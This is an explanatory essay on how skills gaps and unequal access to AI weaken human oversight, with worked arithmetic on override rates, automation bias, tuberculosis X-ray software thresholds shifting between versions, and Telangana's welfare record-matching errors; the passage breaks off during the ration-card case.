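# Skills gaps and unequal access to advanced AI as a safety problem

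## What an operator needs to be able to do

The operator of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the person or organisation that runs it in practice, such as a hospital that uses software to read X-rays, a government office that scores applications, or a shopkeeper who has an AI agent write a program to track stock. Developers, who build the systems, test them before release and fix many of the faults they find, but some faults appear only with particular patients, machines or records, and the operator has to notice those. Operators vary widely in their ability to do this. Some employ specialists who measure a system's errors every month, while others run a product they cannot test, from a company on another continent, for work that nobody on the staff knows how to do.

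Skills gaps and unequal access to AI, often discussed as questions of jobs and economic growth, are also a safety problem because an operator who cannot check, correct or stop a system cannot keep its mistakes from reaching other people. The worry is greatest for lower-income countries, which are those the World Bank classes as low-income or lower-middle-income, but it extends to other countries too. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, searched four databases in English, Spanish and Portuguese and found no eligible study from Latin America. Most Latin American countries are above the two lower income groups, but according to Sánchez, their health systems usually import such tools without evaluating them locally.

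Poor operation can lead to misuse, undetected faults and loss of control. Misuse means using a system for a purpose or in conditions it is unfit for, and the word also covers deliberate harm. For example, an insurer would be misusing a lie detector developed on hotel reviews if it used the scores to reject injury claims. An undetected fault is an error that persists because nobody who could act on it has noticed it. Sánchez describes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in clinical use when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, and staff had not noticed in their routine work that its performance had declined. Loss of control means the operator can no longer correct or stop the system, as with a factory robot whose stop button does not work.

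### Seven abilities

An operator first has to decide which system to use, if any. A vendor's accuracy figure is a poor guide by itself because it describes the vendor's test data, and the operator needs an estimate for the work at hand. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an essay on measuring the time that AI saves, uses a standard statistical rule: after a run of checked outputs with no failures, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly three divided by the number checked. Showing that a system errs less than 1% of the time therefore takes about 300 checked outputs with no errors, and the checker must be able to tell whether each one is correct.

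An operator needs to be able to set the system up for local conditions. Many systems produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it triggers an action, such as a further test. Local calibration means choosing that threshold using data on the people and equipment where the system will be used. Interpreting the outputs is a separate skill that is easy to underrate. A score of 80 might be a probability, a rank or an arbitrary index, and a user who mistakes one for another will act wrongly even if the system is working correctly.

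Noticing faults is harder. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework from a seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law, breaks it into three conditions. The relevant information has to be available, and the person has to detect it and interpret it correctly. Any one of these can fail on its own. A hospital may never record which of the system's warnings turned out to be false, or it may record them in a log that nobody opens. Or a clinician may see the run of false warnings and put it down to an unusual week. Some faults, such as unfairness between groups, show up only when somebody looks at many cases together.

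After noticing a problem, an operator must be able to overrule the system by rejecting or changing its output before it does harm. According to Gaube and colleagues, this requires permission, skill, willingness and a correct grasp of the situation, and the intervention must be feasible with the time and resources available. Stopping the system altogether is a larger step. Whether an operator can take it depends on the last ability, falling back on another way of working, such as a paper register or a second reader, that keeps the work going while the system is off. Without a fallback, stopping the system also stops the work, so the operator has a stop button but can't realistically use it.

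One person does not need to have all seven. *Secure human oversight of AI (2025)* notes that a system's user and its overseer may be different people, and Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. In their example, a tool looks for bleeding in head scans. A radiologist corrects individual reports as they come in, a safety officer or developer watches for a decline in accuracy over months, and a compliance officer enforces the rules. This division makes sense in a large hospital, but a clinic with one technician has the first layer at best, and problems the other two would have caught are missed unless the vendor or a regulator is looking for them.

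### Four kinds of gap

The term "skills gap" loosely covers four different shortages, which the head-scan tool can illustrate. A junior doctor who cannot read a head scan lacks subject expertise, and so has nothing to compare the tool's answer with. A radiologist may read scans very well but lack AI literacy, which is knowledge of how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check what they produce. This radiologist may not know that such tools can go wrong on images from an unfamiliar scanner. Another radiologist sees the mistake and knows its likely cause, but lacks the authority to change the report. A hospital may have all three and still lack the means to find out whether the vendor altered the model last month, because the vendor withholds that information or the tools for testing the model.

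A course can supply the first two of these but not the others. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, make a similar distinction in more philosophical terms. They argue that for oversight to reduce risk, a person needs causal power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. They call power that exists only on paper "pseudo-options", which include a stop button that doesn't work and a workplace that ignores the overseer's actions by default. An operator can also have real authority but risk too much by using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* makes it a principle that overriding the system should not harm a person's career, as it easily can where managers count cases per hour.

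Self-control and intentions fall outside the four gaps. A competent, authorised overseer can still be bored, tired or indifferent, and more training would not fix that. Sterz and colleagues give the example of watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that a normal person's mind wanders.

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, doubts that filling the skills gaps would be enough. Green reviews the experimental evidence and concludes that both lay people and public servants tend to override algorithms in ways that make results worse, and that explaining an algorithm's output can raise people's trust in it even when the output is wrong.

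### The arithmetic of oversight

Suppose a system errs at rate *p*. The operator notices and corrects a share *c* of its wrong outputs, the catch rate, and wrongly rejects a share *f* of its correct outputs, the false override rate. The error rate left after oversight is

*p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

The first term counts the system's errors that the operator misses, and the second counts the errors that the operator adds. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and the operator wrongly rejects 5% of the 900 right ones, adding 45 errors. If the operator catches 50% of the wrong outputs, 50 remain, for a total of 95 errors, or 9.5%. This is barely better than the 10% error rate without an operator. If the operator catches 20%, 80 remain, and the total is 125 errors, or 12.5%, which is worse than having no operator.

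Oversight helps only if the remaining error rate is below *p*. Writing that out and cancelling leaves (1 − *p*)*f* < *pc*, or

*c*/*f* > (1 − *p*)/*p*

The left side measures how much more likely the operator is to reject a wrong output than a right one. The right side depends only on the system and rises steeply as systems improve.

| System's error rate *p* | Ratio *c*/*f* must exceed | Highest tolerable *f* if the operator catches every error | Highest tolerable *f* if the operator catches half |
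|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 9 | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 19 | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 1.0% | 0.5% |

When a system gets 1% of its outputs wrong, even an operator who catches every mistake does net harm if they also reject slightly more than 1% of the correct outputs. The fewer mistakes a system makes, the fewer correct outputs its operator can reject before doing more harm than good.

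The formula assumes that every caught error is corrected and that every false override produces an error. Both assumptions hold for yes-or-no decisions, since rejecting a wrong "yes" gives a right "no", but they can fail in open-ended work. A doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one, which makes oversight less valuable than the formula implies. A false override that only prompts a second test, on the other hand, adds a delay but no error. The formula also gives all errors equal weight. If a missed error does ten times the harm of a false override, the ratio needed at *p* = 1% falls from 99 to 9.9. It can therefore make sense to keep a mediocre overseer for an excellent system if the system's rare failures would be catastrophic.

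A closely related formula in *Beyond AI advice (2026)* shows where subject expertise comes in. It builds the accuracy of a person with an AI adviser from three quantities: how often the person would be right alone, how often the person follows correct advice after first getting the answer wrong, and how often the person gives up a right answer for incorrect advice. Call them *h*, *HR* and *FAR*. Rearranged into the terms used here, and with the person's mistakes independent of the system's,

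*c* = *h*(1 − *FAR*) and *f* = (1 − *h*)(1 − *HR*)

So the catch rate *c* can never exceed *h*. Somebody who would get 60% of cases right unaided cannot catch more than 60% of the system's errors, however well they understand AI. Expertise both raises *c* and lowers the false override rate *f*. With invented but plausible numbers (*h* = 80%, *FAR* = 50%, *HR* = 75%), *c* is 40% and *f* is 5%, so adding the operator to a system that errs 10% of the time raises the error rate to 10.5%. Raising *h* to 90% brings that down to 7.75%. Keeping *h* at 80% and halving *FAR*, which is roughly what one would hope for from AI literacy, gives 8.5%.

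Measured values are scarce. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) had 12 people with teaching experience review an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, after secretly replacing some ratings with wrong ones. The reviewers disputed 44% of the 26 planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. If they had fixed every wrong rating they disputed and introduced an error whenever they disputed a correct one, their review would have reduced total errors only for a system that errs more than about 19% of the time. The study was small, and it recorded disagreements, whereas the formula requires data on corrections. The conditions also favored the reviewers, because they were told to verify the ratings rather than copy them, and every planted score was at least two points off on a five-point scale.

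In an experiment by Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), reported in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, false overrides made people's final judgments worse than the model's. The experiment showed 373 people statements that might be lies, along with a supposed lie-detection model's verdicts. In the group with the more accurate model, people's final judgments scored 0.76, on the same scale as the sepsis model, while the model alone scored 0.90. Participants departed from the model more when it was more confident, especially when it called a statement a lie. Lay people do no better than chance at detecting lies, so *h* was probably near 50% and many bad overrides were to be expected. Loconte and colleagues found that people's overestimates of their own ability explained part of the effect, and they suggest that reluctance to accuse anyone of lying may also have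 contributed. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* adds a motive that probably applies more widely: people responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and they don't feel they are contributing if they approve everything.

The pattern holds over a much larger body of work. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the pair did worse than the better of its two members, by about a third of a standard deviation. Results varied enormously between studies, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, with only small human audits. An earlier analysis of mostly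 older systems, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), had similar results, and found that pairs gained where the human was the stronger member and lost where the AI was. For an operator whose alternative is unaided staff, adding AI still looks worthwhile on average, but the evidence does not support the assumption that adding a person to a good system makes it safer.

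### Automation bias

An operator can oversee a system poorly by overriding it too much or by trusting it too much. The second problem has been studied for longer and is known as automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output despite evidence that it is wrong. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 1992 flight-simulator study in which an automated checklist wrongly recommended shutting down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of the pilots did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice, compared with a quarter of those using a traditional checklist. Acting on a wrong cue in this way is an error of commission. In an error of omission, the person fails to act because the system has given no alert, as when a pilot on autopilot lets the aircraft drift off its altitude with the altimeter in plain view.

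Jovchevski and colleagues also separate a weak form of automation bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they look at it and defer to the machine anyway. More time and a better display might help with the weak form but would do less for the strong form, where the problem is misplaced trust. Both forms require that contrary evidence be available. A health worker who accepts a wrong answer because they have nothing to check it against is not showing automation bias but lacks subject expertise or information.

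In the formula, automation bias lowers *c*, and the opposite tendency, which psychologists call algorithm aversion, raises *f*. General warnings to be sceptical are likely to raise both rates, which by the arithmetic above can do more harm than good. Operators need to be able to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and people are often poor at this. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks (2026)*, participants working on questions where the model had low confidence in its own answer adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong. Experience and training don't reliably protect people either. A later study in the same aviation research found experienced pilots more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones, and researchers have since found that wrong advice can mislead even doctors trained in AI literacy.

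### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied operators in process plants such as chemical works, foresaw much of this before AI reached ordinary workplaces. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why automating a job can make the remaining human part harder. Designers tend to regard the operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. The operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that designers could not work out how to automate, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

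An operator who has to take over a process needs skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects. After months of only watching, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used, and Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice with feedback. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. Those who ran plants by hand would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that time, and takes over just when the process is behaving strangely and requires more skill than usual.

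Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Vigilance experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if managers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator has what Bainbridge called "an impossible task", with no sound basis for judging the computer's decisions.

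The paper recommends giving operators a period of hands-on control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. It also recommends training in general strategies, because nobody can rehearse an unknown fault, and automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and inexpensive. An aircraft in the air cannot simply stop, so somebody or something has to stabilise it first. Bainbridge also wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", which current AI often does not. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people supervise an AI agent that wrote computer code. Participants readily noticed a problem when the code failed visibly, but they often missed defects that passed the available checks, while feeling confident. A visible failure made them more alert for a while. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects on tasks that came directly after one, but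 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. The numbers are small, but a single good output seems to have been enough to put people at ease again.

The 1983 paper's argument about knowledge also applies to a benefits clerk, although the clerk has no fine motor skill to lose and usually has more than a few seconds to respond. Gaube and colleagues make the same point about present systems, that using AI can erode the expertise needed to oversee it, a loss known as deskilling. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. That fits the table above, where the ratio rises from 9 to 99 as the system's error rate falls from 10% to 1%.

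Bainbridge worried about plants whose staff had once run them by hand, but whose later operators would lack those skills. A clinic that buys X-ray software because it has never had a radiologist is in the same position as those later operators from the first day.

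## Tuberculosis X-ray software whose settings must be chosen locally

Many tuberculosis programmes are in the position of that clinic. Tuberculosis, a bacterial infection that usually attacks the lungs, made an estimated 10.7 million people ill in 2024 and killed 1.23 million. Medicines can cure it, but health workers first have to find the people who have it. *Bridging the analog divide* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2026) reports that over 80% of people with tuberculosis do not have a cough lasting more than two weeks, the most common reason for referral. A chest X-ray can show the disease in people who feel well, but trained radiologists are scarce in many of the countries with the most tuberculosis. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software reads the X-ray in their place, and how many sick people it finds depends on a numerical setting that the operator has to choose.

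### How a score leads to a sputum test

The software looks for signs of tuberculosis in a digital X-ray and gives the image a score, from 0 to 100 in some products and from 0 to 1 in others. The operator, usually a screening programme, sets a threshold. Anyone who scores above it gives a sample of sputum, mucus coughed up from the lungs. A laboratory then tests the sample for the bacteria, often on a GeneXpert machine, which runs a rapid molecular test. Only the sputum test confirms the disease. A person with tuberculosis who has no symptoms and scores below the threshold will probably go home with an all-clear.

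Sensitivity is the share of people with tuberculosis whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the software does not flag. The World Health Organization (WHO) set a target of at least 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity for this kind of tool. If a programme screens 1,000 people, 20 of whom have tuberculosis, with a product that exactly meets the target, the software flags 18 of the 20 and misses 2. It also flags 294 of the 980 others, so the laboratory runs 312 tests to find 18 cases. Lowering the threshold would catch more people with tuberculosis but send more people without it for testing, and raising it would do the reverse.

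A score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of tuberculosis, and the same score can mean different things in different products. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a South African comparison of 12 products in which sensitivity at a threshold of 0.5 ranged from below 50% to 89.1%.

Since 2021, WHO has recommended CAD as a substitute for human readers for people aged 15 and over. According to WHO's *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, the accuracy of three products was in much the same range as that of human readers. Those readers may have been more skilled than the ones available in many places, where general practitioners without radiology training read the X-rays. Codlin, Dao and colleagues had ten clinicians in Ho Chi Minh City read 1,466 X-rays, and on average they caught 79.0% of the cases with a specificity of 84.8%. A product called Genki, with its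 threshold set to catch the same share, reached a specificity of 95.2%. The study counted people as healthy, without testing their sputum, if both a radiologist and another CAD product had found their X-rays normal, so it could not detect cases that both had missed. Even so, a programme without radiologists has good reason to use the software.

### What WHO asks of a programme

WHO wants programmes to calibrate locally because the evaluations it reviewed found large differences in accuracy between places, even when the product and threshold were the same. WHO's 2021 toolkit for screening programmes, *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, gives several reasons for these differences. Community screening picks up milder disease than a clinic does, and HIV can make tuberculosis harder to see on an X-ray. Scars from earlier tuberculosis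 can look like active disease. A human reader can allow for a patient's age and history, but according to *Early user perspectives on using computer-aided detection software*, the products then on the market scored only the image.

The toolkit sets out a study for the programme to run among the people it plans to screen. Everyone in the study has an X-ray and a sputum test, whatever the score, because a programme that tests only high scorers cannot count the cases among low scorers. The toolkit's sample sizes follow a standard formula. To estimate sensitivity to within five percentage points, the study needs

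*n* = 1.96² × *s*(1 − *s*) / 0.05²

confirmed cases, where *s* is the sensitivity that the programme expects. If *s* is 90%, *n* is 138. Where 2% of people have tuberculosis, finding 138 cases means testing 6,900 people, and where 0.5% have it, 27,600. At the $13 per test that the toolkit assumes, the tests alone would cost about $90,000 or $360,000. A single site that runs ten tests a day, 20 days a month, would need almost three years for the smaller of these studies.

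A programme that has stored X-rays from people with known sputum results can use those instead, and then needs only 138 people with tuberculosis and 138 without. But patients in a clinic's files are usually sicker than people at a community screening, so a threshold that suits those patients may be too high for the screening. Both designs require ethics approval and someone to manage the data. WHO's online tool does the calculations, but the programme still has to decide how many extra tests it will pay for to find one more case.

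Not every programme can run such a study, and the Stop TB Partnership's *Introduction to Threshold Selection*, a training module, describes cheaper options. A programme can take the threshold from the vendor or a published study and leave it alone ("set and forget"). It can start that way and adjust the threshold when something goes wrong, for example when very few sputum tests come back positive. Or it can revise the threshold in planned rounds of analysis until it reaches a stated target. This last option can run alongside normal screening, but it takes substantial statistical skill, and the module suggests that a programme may have to hire an expert.

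Delft Imaging, the Dutch company that makes CAD4TB, also offers to calibrate the software for buyers who order through the Partnership's procurement service, using up to 200 X-rays, half of them from people with tuberculosis. With 100 tuberculosis cases, the margin of error on a sensitivity of 90% is about six percentage points, so the offer is worth having, but Delft makes it only once.

According to the module, only the manufacturer can change the threshold inside the software. Staff who have worked out a better threshold must ask the vendor to enter it, or ignore the software's classification and compare each raw score with their threshold by hand.

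### One threshold, three versions

A carefully chosen threshold can become wrong when the vendor updates the software. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023) examined this in *CAD4TB software updates*, using data from rural KwaZulu-Natal in South Africa, an upper-middle-income country. A mobile camp X-rayed 9,912 residents and asked 5,594 of them for sputum because they had symptoms or scored above 25 on version 5 of CAD4TB. Of these, 4,976 produced a sample, and 99 had confirmed tuberculosis. The researchers later ran the same X-rays through versions 6 and 7.

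| | Version 5 | Version 6 | Version 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (0.5 = guessing, 1 = perfect) | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Median score | 28 | 35 | 11 |
| Threshold that best matches the radiologist's sensitivity | 40 | 47 | 20 |
| Share of people sent for testing at that threshold | 27.0% | 23.7% | 33.5% |
| Share of people sent for testing at threshold 40 | 27.0% | 45.9% | 10.3% |
| Share of confirmed cases missed at threshold 40 | 20.2% | 11.1% | 33.3% |

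The accuracy measure in the top row is the probability that a randomly chosen person with tuberculosis scores higher than a randomly chosen person without it. It depends only on the order of the scores. If a developer halved every score, accuracy would stay the same, but a threshold of 40 would do what 80 had done. The real change was less regular but had the same kind of effect. A senior radiologist caught 80.8% of the cases, and the software came close to that with a threshold of 40 on version 5, 47 on version 6 and 20 on version 7.

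Suppose a programme using version 5 with a threshold of 40 installs version 7 without changing the threshold. Among these 9,912 people, the software would have sent about 2,680 for testing before the update and about 1,020 after it. It would have missed 20 of the 99 cases before and 33 after. A manager unaware that the scale has changed could easily mistake this for an efficiency gain. Testing costs fall by more than 60%, the laboratory catches up with its work, and the share of tests that come back positive rises from about 3% to 6.5%. Cases found drop from 79 to 66, but the manager might attribute that to less disease in the area, since none of these figures show that 13 more people with tuberculosis went home untreated.

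The whole reduction in testing comes from using the wrong threshold. At the correct threshold of 20, version 7 would have missed as many known cases as version 5 and sent more people for testing, 33.5% instead of 27.0%.

WHO advises programmes to keep monitoring after the initial calibration, including the share of X-rays the software flags as abnormal. A fall from 27% to 10% in the week of an update would stand out, but whoever saw it would need to know that fewer abnormal results could mean a problem with the software.

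The percentages in the South African study cover different groups of people. At threshold 40, version 5 had a specificity of 57.4%, meaning it wrongly flagged 42.6% of people without tuberculosis, yet it referred only 27.0% of people for testing. The specificity covers the 4,976 people with sputum results, who already had symptoms or suspicious X-rays, while the referral share covers all 9,912 people. The share of missed cases covers only the 99 confirmed cases. The true number of missed cases is probably higher at every threshold, because nobody tested the sputum of the 4,318 people with low scores and no symptoms. The comparison may also slightly favour version 5, because it was used to help choose who gave sputum.

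An update can also push scores up. Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, ran two versions of a South Korean product on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had tuberculosis. The median score rose from 0.35 to 0.61. At a threshold of 0.217, the old version caught 253 cases and sent 1,568 people for testing. At that threshold, the new version would have sent 2,138 people, or 36% more, to find 17 more cases. When Codlin and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.480, the new version also found 253 cases, with 4% more tests than the old one. A programme that had kept the old threshold would soon notice, because its laboratory would fall behind. Bainbridge wanted failures to be obvious, and this one comes much closer to that than a sudden drop in referrals does.

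*Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) compared versions 6 and 7 on 6,524 people, most of them in Lesotho, a lower-middle-income country, and the rest in South Africa. Version 7 was clearly more accurate this time, at 0.87 against 0.83, but the scale had shifted as it had in KwaZulu-Natal. Catching 90% of cases required a threshold of 52 on version 6 and 21 on version 7.

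The right threshold also varied with the X-ray machine. Across five machines, version 6 needed thresholds between 51 and 54 for 90% sensitivity, while version 7 needed thresholds between 7 and 39. Some of that spread must be chance, because the machine that needed 39 had imaged only 17 people with tuberculosis, and one or two of their scores could have changed its threshold substantially. Version 7 also needed a threshold of 38 for people who had previously had tuberculosis, against 16 for everyone else. But separate thresholds for different groups do not always help much. Chen and colleagues cite a Ugandan study in which thresholds tailored to age and sex raised sensitivity only from 75.0% to 76.9%.

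The X-ray machine's software can cause the same problem. According to *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, an upgrade to breast-screening equipment in the United Kingdom tripled the share of women whom a commercial AI system recalled for further tests. Choosing a new threshold cut that share from 47.7% to 13.0%.

Vendors give operators little help with this. Fehr and colleagues found that manufacturers did not tell users what had changed between versions, because they considered the information proprietary. A programme therefore cannot tell whether an update only makes the software faster, in which case the old threshold should still work, or contains a retrained model that may need a new one. Two years later Codlin, Vo and colleagues made the same complaint. In a draft specification, WHO (2024) asks manufacturers seeking its prequalification,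 a form of quality approval, for a table of earlier versions, with the changes, the reasons for them and the tests that followed. The table goes to WHO's assessors, but the people running screening programmes need it too.

A programme that has kept its old X-rays and sputum results can do some of the checking itself. If the vendor allows it, the programme can run the images through the new version and find the threshold that catches as many of the known cases as before. Fehr and colleagues were unsure whether this would be enough or whether each update needs a new pilot study. Chen and colleagues recommend running the old and new versions side by side before switching, with a plan for returning to the old version.

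### The procedure in Tondo

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper way to choose a threshold than WHO's study. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical aid organisation, developed the method in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila where a third of the 654,000 residents live in extreme poverty. The World Bank classed the Philippines as lower-middle-income at the time. From May 2022, a truck with a digital X-ray machine visited Tondo's neighbourhoods about three times a week, and a radiologist on site read the images. MSF then brought in version 7 of CAD4TB to screen more people.

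The team began with its radiologists' past decisions. Of 641 people whose X-rays they had read, the radiologists had sent 224, or 35%, for a sputum test. The team ran the same 641 X-rays through the software and sorted them from highest to lowest score. The 224th score was 27.03, so a threshold of about 27 would have sent as many people for testing as the radiologists had. The team started with a threshold of 25 to miss fewer cases and expected to raise it later.

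The laboratory could take 30 samples a day based on CAD scores, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so the software could refer at most about 35% of them without delaying results. Delays mattered because many people in Tondo move around for work and might be gone before a late result came back. MSF bought an extra GeneXpert machine and later another, and hired a technician for each.

In the first two weeks the software referred 33 of 88 people, or 37.5%, which was over the limit. The team calculated that a threshold of 28 would have referred 29 of them. Staff at first resisted making the screening less sensitive, but they accepted the change after a review of sputum results by score suggested that it would miss very few cases. Nearly eight months later the team reviewed the results in more detail. Only 7 of 473 tests on people who scored from 28 to 31 were positive, compared with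 12 of 347 for scores from 32 to 35. A threshold of 32 would have avoided 402 of the 2,218 tests and missed 7 of the 340 cases, or one case for every 57 tests avoided. The team judged this trade-off acceptable and raised the threshold to 32 in July 2023.

| Threshold | People screened | Referred by the software | Positive sputum tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88 | 33 (37.5%) | 2 of 32 |
| 28 | 7,994 | 2,608 (32.6%) | 392 of 2,585 |
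| 32 | 5,658 | 1,396 (24.7%) | 239 of 1,377 |

In the year to October 2023, the project screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases, a yield of 4.3%. The three rows of the table add up to 13,740 people, which would make the yield 4.6%. If the team had used the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 60, it would have missed 88 of the 340 cases it checked, or 26%. Carnimeo and colleagues also give this loss as 15.5%, but that figure covers only the cases lost by raising the threshold from 50 to 60.

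The calculation takes little more than a sorted list, but the project drew on a lot of skill. An MSF radiologist and a radiographer trained at Delft's headquarters in the Netherlands. They spent three weeks in Tondo teaching the staff on the job, and gave local doctors a full day's introduction. Outside experts warned the team that version 7 would probably need a lower threshold than version 6. Other people entered paper forms into a database, analysed the results and interviewed 15 staff members and officials about how the software worked.

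Anyone with symptoms gave sputum whatever the software's score, and a radiologist who disagreed with a low score could refer the patient anyway. One staff member rated their confidence in the software at 70 out of 100 because it had passed some X-rays that clearly showed something wrong. A clinic with one technician could adopt the sorted list, but it would have nobody to notice such mistakes.

### Cases below the threshold

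The Tondo team hoped that matching its radiologists' referral rate would also match their sensitivity, but a radiologist and software can each refer 35% of people without choosing the same ones, and one may choose better. In the South African data, the radiologist would have referred 20.2% of people and caught 80.8% of the known cases. Version 7 referred 33.5% at a threshold of 20 and 10.3% at a threshold of 40, with sensitivities of 79.8% and 66.7%. The threshold that matched the radiologist's referral rate must lie between those two, and its sensitivity must lie between theirs. A programme that followed the Tondo method there would therefore have sent as many people for testing as the radiologist and missed more of the known cases. The radiologist was also an imperfect standard, having missed 19 of the 99 cases.

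The later adjustments in Tondo did use sputum results, but almost all of those results came from people above the threshold. Just below it, the team had results for only 53 people, with scores from 24 to 27, and one of them had tuberculosis. With so few tests, the true rate among such people could be anywhere from close to zero to about 10%. Most of the 53 had probably given sputum because they had symptoms or because a radiologist was worried, so they do not represent everyone with similar scores.

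While the threshold was 28, 5,386 people scored below it. If 1% of them had undetected tuberculosis, the project missed about 54 cases and the software caught 392, for a sensitivity of about 88%. Carnimeo and colleagues report sensitivities of 96% and 97% for thresholds of 28 and 32, but they could count only the cases that testing found.

Researchers disagree about how much the untested people matter. *Computer-aided detection thresholds for digital chest radiography interpretation* (2024), which used CAD4TB in community screening, reports that assuming they were healthy gave results similar to those of other methods. Chen and colleagues are more worried by the same work, noting that estimates of how many people had tuberculosis ranged from 0.83% to 2.72%, depending on how the analysts treated those without a test. Given this threefold range, the assumption looks like a weak basis for concluding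 that few people with tuberculosis score below a threshold.

A programme could check by testing a random sample of low scorers, as Chen and colleagues recommend. If 300 such tests produced no positives, the programme could be 95% confident, by the rule of three from the previous section, that fewer than about 1% of low scorers would test positive. In Tondo, those tests would have used ten days of the laboratory's capacity for CAD referrals and cost about $3,900 at WHO's assumed price. *Computer-aided interpretation of chest radiography reveals the spectrum of tuberculosis*, an earlier paper on the South African screening, goes further and recommends testing everybody's sputum during a pilot. But even sputum tests miss cases. Chen and colleagues describe a study of people who lived with tuberculosis patients, in which the routine single test detected only 7 of the 23 who already had the disease.

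## Welfare offices that could not correct their own software

A radiologist in Tondo who disagreed with the software could send the patient for a sputum test to settle the matter. Welfare officials in Telangana, a state in southern India, had no comparable check when software linked a poor family to a car it did not own. Many poorer households in India, a lower-middle-income country, depend on ration cards, which entitle them to subsidised grain from local shops. In 2016 Telangana started Samagra Vedika, a system that combines records from many departments into one profile of each resident, and it later used the profiles to judge who qualified for a card. The errors drew wide attention in January 2024, when Al Jazeera published an investigation by The Reporters' Collective, a group of Indian journalists.

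### How two records become one person

Entity resolution means deciding whether two records describe the same person or household. This would be simple if every department used the same identification number or spelled names the same way. According to Amnesty International's (2024) study of the technology behind Samagra Vedika, all of Telangana's databases contained names and addresses, and some also had a date of birth or a father's name, but the format of the entries varied widely. A rule requiring identical spelling would treat "Mohd Khan" and "Mohammed Khan" as two people, so the software has to estimate how likely two records are to match.

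Such software works in three stages. First it cleans the data, sorts similar records into groups, and compares only records within a group, because comparing every pair of Telangana's more than 380 million records would take about 72 quadrillion comparisons. Next it scores each pair for similarity and counts the pair as a match if the score passes a threshold. Finally it gathers the matched pairs into clusters, each of which is supposed to be one person. One wrong match can do extra damage at this stage, because it may pull a stranger's other records into the cluster as well.

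As in X-ray screening, someone has to choose a threshold, which here is how similar two names must be to count as one person. One simple measure of similarity divides the number of words two names share by the number of distinct words across the two, so "Syed Ali" and "Syed Hyder Ali" score 2/3, or 0.67. A threshold of 0.6 would merge these two men. A threshold of 0.8 would keep them apart, but it would also split one man into two if he gave his middle name to one office and left it out at another. Samagra Vedika appears to combine names with addresses, phone numbers, birth dates and fathers' names, though its exact method is secret.

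If the threshold is too high, a car owner may keep drawing subsidised grain at the state's expense, but if it is too low, a family without a car may lose its food. Amnesty International argues that pressure to show savings pushes governments towards the second error. When Telangana's IT department presented the system to the World Bank, it put savings first and mentioned false accusations of fraud only much later. This order suggests that savings were the state's priority, but it doesn't show what threshold the state chose. Telangana has about nine million ration cards, so wrongly linking 1% of those households to somebody else's property would affect about 90,000 households.

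### The rickshaw puller's car

Bismillah Bee, a 67-year-old woman in a Hyderabad slum, received subsidised food until 2016, when the state cancelled her family's ration card. She applied for a new one and waited more than four years. In 2021 officials rejected the application, saying that her husband, Syed Ali, owned a car. He was a rickshaw puller, and he died of mouth cancer that year. Bee and the activists helping her found that the car belonged to someone with a similar name. South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) identifies the owner as Syed Hyder Ali.

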